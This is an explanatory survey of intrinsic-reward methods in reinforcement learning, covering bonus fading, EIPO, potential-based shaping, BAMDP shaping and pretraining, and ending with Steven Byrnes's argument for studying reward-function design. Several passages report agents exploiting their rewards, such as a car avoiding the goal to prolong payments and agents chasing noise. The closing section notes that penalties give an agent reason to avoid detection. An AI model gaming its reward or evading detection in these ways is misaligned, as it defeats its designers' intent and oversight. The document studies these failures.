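Researchers usually fix the weight of the intrinsic bonus and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, shows in a four-room grid that this weight can be too large or too small. With a weight of 5, the agent practically ignored the extrinsic reward until the bonus had decayed. With too small a weight, it tended to settle for a nearby goal rather than explore further.

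Chen and colleagues built a small environment where the agent earns extrinsic reward for every step it spends at a spot near the top of the map. A corridor at the bottom contains coloured dots that move to new random positions in each episode, so they never stop producing a novelty bonus. The agent with a plain novelty bonus earned less extrinsic reward than the agent without one.

### Fading or constraining the bonus

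The simplest way to move an agent from curiosity to a specified goal is to reduce the weight of the intrinsic bonus during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* writes this weight as $\eta_t$, which can shrink with time, and warns that a persistent bonus may bias the final policy. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent maximises only the extrinsic reward. The designer still has to guess when the agent will have explored enough.

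In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge and steadily reduced its intrinsic bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. They think the agent did well early on because the bonus passed through weights that happened to suit the game better than the default weight. The failure shows that an agent may still depend on its bonus long after it has started to earn extrinsic rewards.

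Chen and colleagues let the learning process set the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets the agent maximise the sum of both rewards, but only with a policy that earns as much extrinsic reward as the best possible policy would. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so EIPO trains two policies side by side.

1. One policy learns to maximise the extrinsic reward alone.
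2. The other learns to maximise $(1+\alpha)\,r^E + r^I$, where $r^E$ is the extrinsic reward and $r^I$ the bonus.
3. The program compares how much extrinsic reward the two policies earn. It raises $\alpha$ if the mixed policy earns less and lowers $\alpha$ if it earns more.

In the example with the lasting bonus, novelty outweighs the goal when $\alpha$ is below about 1.2. In the environment with the moving dots, $\alpha$ fell for the first 500,000 steps, levelled off once the agent found the goal, and then rose. EIPO did better there than agents with a plain bonus or no bonus.

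Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had an estimated 65% chance of outscoring an agent without a bonus, and a 59% chance of outscoring one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. The value of $\alpha$ rose over time in most games but fell in some, so no fixed schedule would suit both patterns. In Carnival, the score jumped late in training while $\alpha$ was falling.

The improvement is moderate, and preliminary tests with a different bonus gave less consistent gains. The practical method satisfies the constraint only approximately, because it compares the mixed policy with another policy that is still learning. If neither policy has found the goal, neither receives any extrinsic reward, and the comparison does not discourage the agent from seeking novelty, so it could remain stuck watching a noisy television.

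### Bonuses that cancel out

Another approach is to choose a bonus that can't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping has this property. The designer assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to every state, and the agent receives

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

in addition to its extrinsic reward. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

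$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big).$$

Each potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state is set before the agent acts. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

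In the five-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, let the potential be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in cells 1 to 4, and 0 once the episode is over. An agent that walks straight to cell 5 receives extra rewards of 0.225, 0.2, 0.175 and −0.75. The first three encourage it to keep going, and the last cancels them, so their discounted sum is 0. If the agent instead received the potential itself as a bonus on entering each cell, pacing between cells 3 and 4 would be worth 5.82, while walking to the goal would be worth only 2.04.

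The potential must be zero at the end of every episode, or the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return. Suppose a trapdoor two steps away ends the episode but has a potential of 2. Falling through it is then worth $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$, more than the 0.729 for reaching the goal.

Curiosity bonuses don't fit this form directly, because they depend on everything the agent has seen and not only on its current state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, showed how to convert them. The agent receives its bonuses $F_n$ as usual until the last step of the episode, when it has to repay them:

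$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 0.1 on each of the first three steps has a total discounted value of 0.271. Subtracting 0.372 from the reward on the fourth step cancels this, because 0.372 discounted over three steps is also 0.271. The proof requires that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions, so it applies to novelty and prediction error but not to empowerment.

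A large penalty at the end can teach the agent that the places where episodes end are bad, and in exploration these are often the places it most needs to reach. A normalised version avoids this by subtracting the average bonus at each step, so the expected final penalty is zero.

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The table compares a weak bonus (0.005 for a new state, with $\gamma = 0.99$) and a strong one (0.025, with $\gamma = 0.995$).

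| Reward | Weak bonus: training steps | Weak bonus: final episode length | Strong bonus: training steps | Strong bonus: final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not converge | – |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Converted bonus | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not converge | – |
| Converted and normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

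The normalised conversion helped most when the plain bonus interfered most with the task. With the weak bonus, the plain version was slightly faster, and training without any bonus eventually produced the shortest episodes. In all cases, the bonus relied on the designers knowing that the key mattered, because it counted combinations of position and whether the agent held the key.

This success doesn't extend to long episodes. The penalty that cancels the bonuses at the end of an episode grows exponentially with the episode's length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a bonus of 0.02 per step, it reaches nearly 46,000 after 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the converted bonus never earned any extrinsic reward, and Forbes and colleagues traced the failure to this growth. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) had generalised the conversion so that bonuses could be cancelled sooner,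 but even cancelling each one after a single step led to lower scores than the plain bonus.

The 2025 study offers an alternative, ADOPS, which adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change the agent's choice. ADOPS estimates extrinsic and intrinsic returns separately. It lowers the bonus if the bonus makes an action look better when the extrinsic estimate says it is worse, and raises the bonus in the opposite case. The proof uses exact values, but the estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers phased in the correction. This version did better than the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, over 20 runs of each.

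### Rewarding information that helps

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, ask what a bonus ought to reward in the first place. They treat the agent's situation as a pair: its physical state $s_t$ and its history $h_t$, which contains everything it has observed so far. The value of this pair to an ideal learner has two components:

$$V^*(s_t,h_t) = \underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_t) - V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

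The value of opportunity is what the current position would be worth to a learner that had observed nothing yet. The value of information is how much the agent's experience adds to that worth.

Suppose a goal worth 1 is equally likely to be in the room on the left or on the right, each one step away, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent without information tries one room and, if it is wrong, reaches the other two steps later, so its position is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.905$. If it checks the left room, finds it empty and comes back, it is in the same place, but its situation is now worth 1. The value of opportunity is still 0.905, and the value of information has risen from 0 to 0.095, whereas watching television would have left it at 0.

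Novelty and prediction-error bonuses are proxies for the value of information, while a reward for getting closer to a known goal is a proxy for the value of opportunity. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that a poor proxy can mislead even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly. In the paper's example, the agent starts by choosing permanently between two modes of a machine. One mode reveals whether an alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display dark. The other keeps the display flashing random digits and colours, by a rule the agent already knows. An agent rewarded for surprise or empowerment always chooses the flashing display, however much it values the future. An agent with a certain count bonus does too, if the bonus counts over enough steps. If its owner later set it a task that depended on the alarm, the agent would not know whether the alarm will ever ring,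 which was the only useful fact it could have learned.

Lidayan and colleagues extend potential-based shaping to histories. The potential $\phi(h)$ can depend on all of the agent's experience, and the bonus is $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$. In meta-learning, where a program searches for a good learning algorithm, such a bonus never changes which algorithm is best. For an ordinary agent that learns a policy, they also require $\phi$ to be bounded and never decrease during training. Then, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the best policy for the combined reward loses less than $\varepsilon$ of extrinsic return after some point in training. This holds because the bonuses within an episode telescope, so only the potential at the episode's end depends on the policy, and a bounded potential that never decreases must eventually almost stop rising.

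In one example, an agent chooses among 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus for an untried lever is 0.9 higher than for a familiar one. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull gives the same bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. This agent explored more than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the rewarded lever. A bonus for varied recent choices instead kept the agent switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

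The more realistic test was Mountain Car, in which a car starts in a valley and is too weak to drive straight up to a flag. It must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three ways of getting the car to climb.

- They paid it for its current distance from the bottom of the valley. It climbed higher early on but then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the payments.
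- They used the current distance as a conventional potential. This left the best policy unchanged but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back.
- They used the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, as the potential. The car reached the flag sooner than without a bonus and didn't learn to avoid it.

The car's greatest distance is bounded by the width of the track and can only grow, so it meets both conditions. It also reflects the designers' knowledge that the car had to get further uphill and that either direction would do. A potential equal to the number of colours the car had seen would meet the same conditions and give the same guarantee, but probably wouldn't help the car reach the flag.

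### What the guarantees leave out

These proofs concern which policy is best for a given reward. They don't guarantee that an agent will find that policy, or find it within a given time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with the converted bonus earned nothing, even though the proofs applied to that bonus.

These guarantees also assume that the extra rewards cancel, which software can prevent. Many algorithms store old transitions and learn from them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since a transition was stored, an earlier bonus may no longer match the later penalty meant to cancel it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when guarantees still hold with stored transitions, learned value estimates and automatic rescaling of rewards. How fast a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner remains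 an open question.

The most important assumption of potential-based shaping is that a correct extrinsic reward already exists. If the extrinsic reward is wrong, shaping preserves the wrong optimum. In NetHack, for example, eating the hallucinogenic corpse and mistaking a passing monster for the oracle could still be optimal under the agent's reward. If there is no extrinsic reward, every policy is equally good, and shaping cannot supply a goal because every policy still receives the same total. An ordinary curiosity bonus can direct an agent in a reward-free environment only because it does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

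### What remains after the reward changes

A designer can also train an agent on a curiosity bonus first and replace the bonus with the task's reward later. The network keeps its weights when the reward changes, so the agent begins the task with the behavior it has already learned.

Some evidence suggests that these habits are useful. Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved them to other levels. Agents that used learned features had a head start on two new levels over agents that started from scratch. Those that used random features had a head start only on the level with the same colour scheme as the first. Curiosity was the only reward throughout, so the experiment shows that behaviour can carry over to a new level but not that it suits a new goal.

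In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) first trained agents to seek empowerment in a grid world, then changed the goal by rewarding them for reaching a particular cell. Over a 32-step horizon, empowerment was nearly useless as a signal because the agent could reach almost any cell from almost any other. They therefore summed empowerment over many horizons and gave the longer ones less weight. Agents pre-trained this way adapted faster to new goals, but people still specified each goal by writing its reward.

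Behaviour learned in pretraining could plausibly also interfere with the new goal, though this is a conjecture that these experiments weren't designed to test. An agent that seeks empowerment avoids the end of the five-cell corridor. If pretraining left it with a 1% chance of stepping into cell 5 on each visit to cell 4, it would need an average of 100 visits to cell 4 to receive its first reward. A policy may also keep its old behaviour in situations that training on the new reward never reaches.

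It is well documented that agents keep seeking novelty while the bonus is present. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with random network distillation seek out danger once they have used up the easy sources of novelty, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls". Presumably they do this because they have seldom survived danger long enough for it to become familiar. This doesn't show that an agent will keep seeking novelty after the bonus is gone. Scores fell when Forbes and colleagues faded out the bonus, which suggests that some exploratory skills may not last without it.

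Unsafe exploration is a separate problem, because the damage may happen before the agent has learned anything about the goal. In one of the 2024 tests, agents had to walk along a cliff 50 squares wide, and falling off carried a large penalty. Average returns stayed below −100 for agents with a plain bonus, a converted bonus or none, which indicates that they kept falling. Falls only slow learning in a simulator, but a robot could break on its first one, and a guarantee about its eventual policy would not prevent that.

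### The case for studying reward functions

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), argues that reward function design should be its own research field. A reward function is a tiny part of a program, but it strongly influences what the program learns to do. AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs had been reversed, it would have become superhumanly good at losing. Byrnes claims that a much more capable agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and he thinks nobody yet knows what the right one would be.

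Obvious candidates for a reward function fail in ways that are easy to miss. A penalty for bad behaviour, for example, applies only when the reward function detects that behaviour, so the agent has as much reason to avoid detection as to behave well. Yet Byrnes estimates that a typical textbook devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the remaining 300 pages or so to how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from pleasure and pain much more than they study the innate drives that determine what is pleasant or painful. These drives sometimes lead people to be compassionate and follow norms, so he proposes finding out how and using the answer as a starting point for AI. His list of existing ideas for reward functions includes curiosity, reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning, and he wants the list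 to be much longer.

One objection is that the brain may not be a reinforcement learner. Some neuroscientists dislike the term because it implies that reward comes from the environment, or that the brain maximises a discounted sum. Byrnes considers this mostly a dispute about words, because he uses the term for any system that learns from the consequences of its actions. Singh and colleagues also avoid implying that reward comes from the environment, because they place the critic that computes rewards inside the animal.

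Researchers could also infer the reward from people instead of inventing it. Byrnes doubts that this would solve the problems he worries about most. An AI that learns its own model of the world has no variable labelled "human", so its designers would first have to find out which parts of the model represent people and their values. Byrnes also questions whether a very powerful AI would be safe if it wanted whatever a particular person wants at the moment. Researchers could still combine the two approaches, using inference to gather evidence about what people want and then designing how the agent should use it.

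The AlphaZero example probably makes the link between reward and behaviour look tighter than it is. Every game ends in a clear result, so the program constantly receives feedback on the only thing that matters. An agent with broader abilities will meet situations its training never covered, where its behaviour depends on how it generalises as well as on its reward. Byrnes himself warns against treating a reward function as the trained agent's goal.

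Byrnes also expects the most capable systems to be reinforcement learning agents that work more like brains than language models do. His concern about reward functions doesn't depend on this forecast, since developers already train language models by reinforcement learning. The proposal to borrow from the brain depends on it more, because an innate drive might not work in a system that learns differently. The proposal also depends on incomplete neuroscience. Byrnes has hypotheses about how innate drives produce human social instincts, but he says they need much more experimental data, especially on how the relevant brain cells connect.
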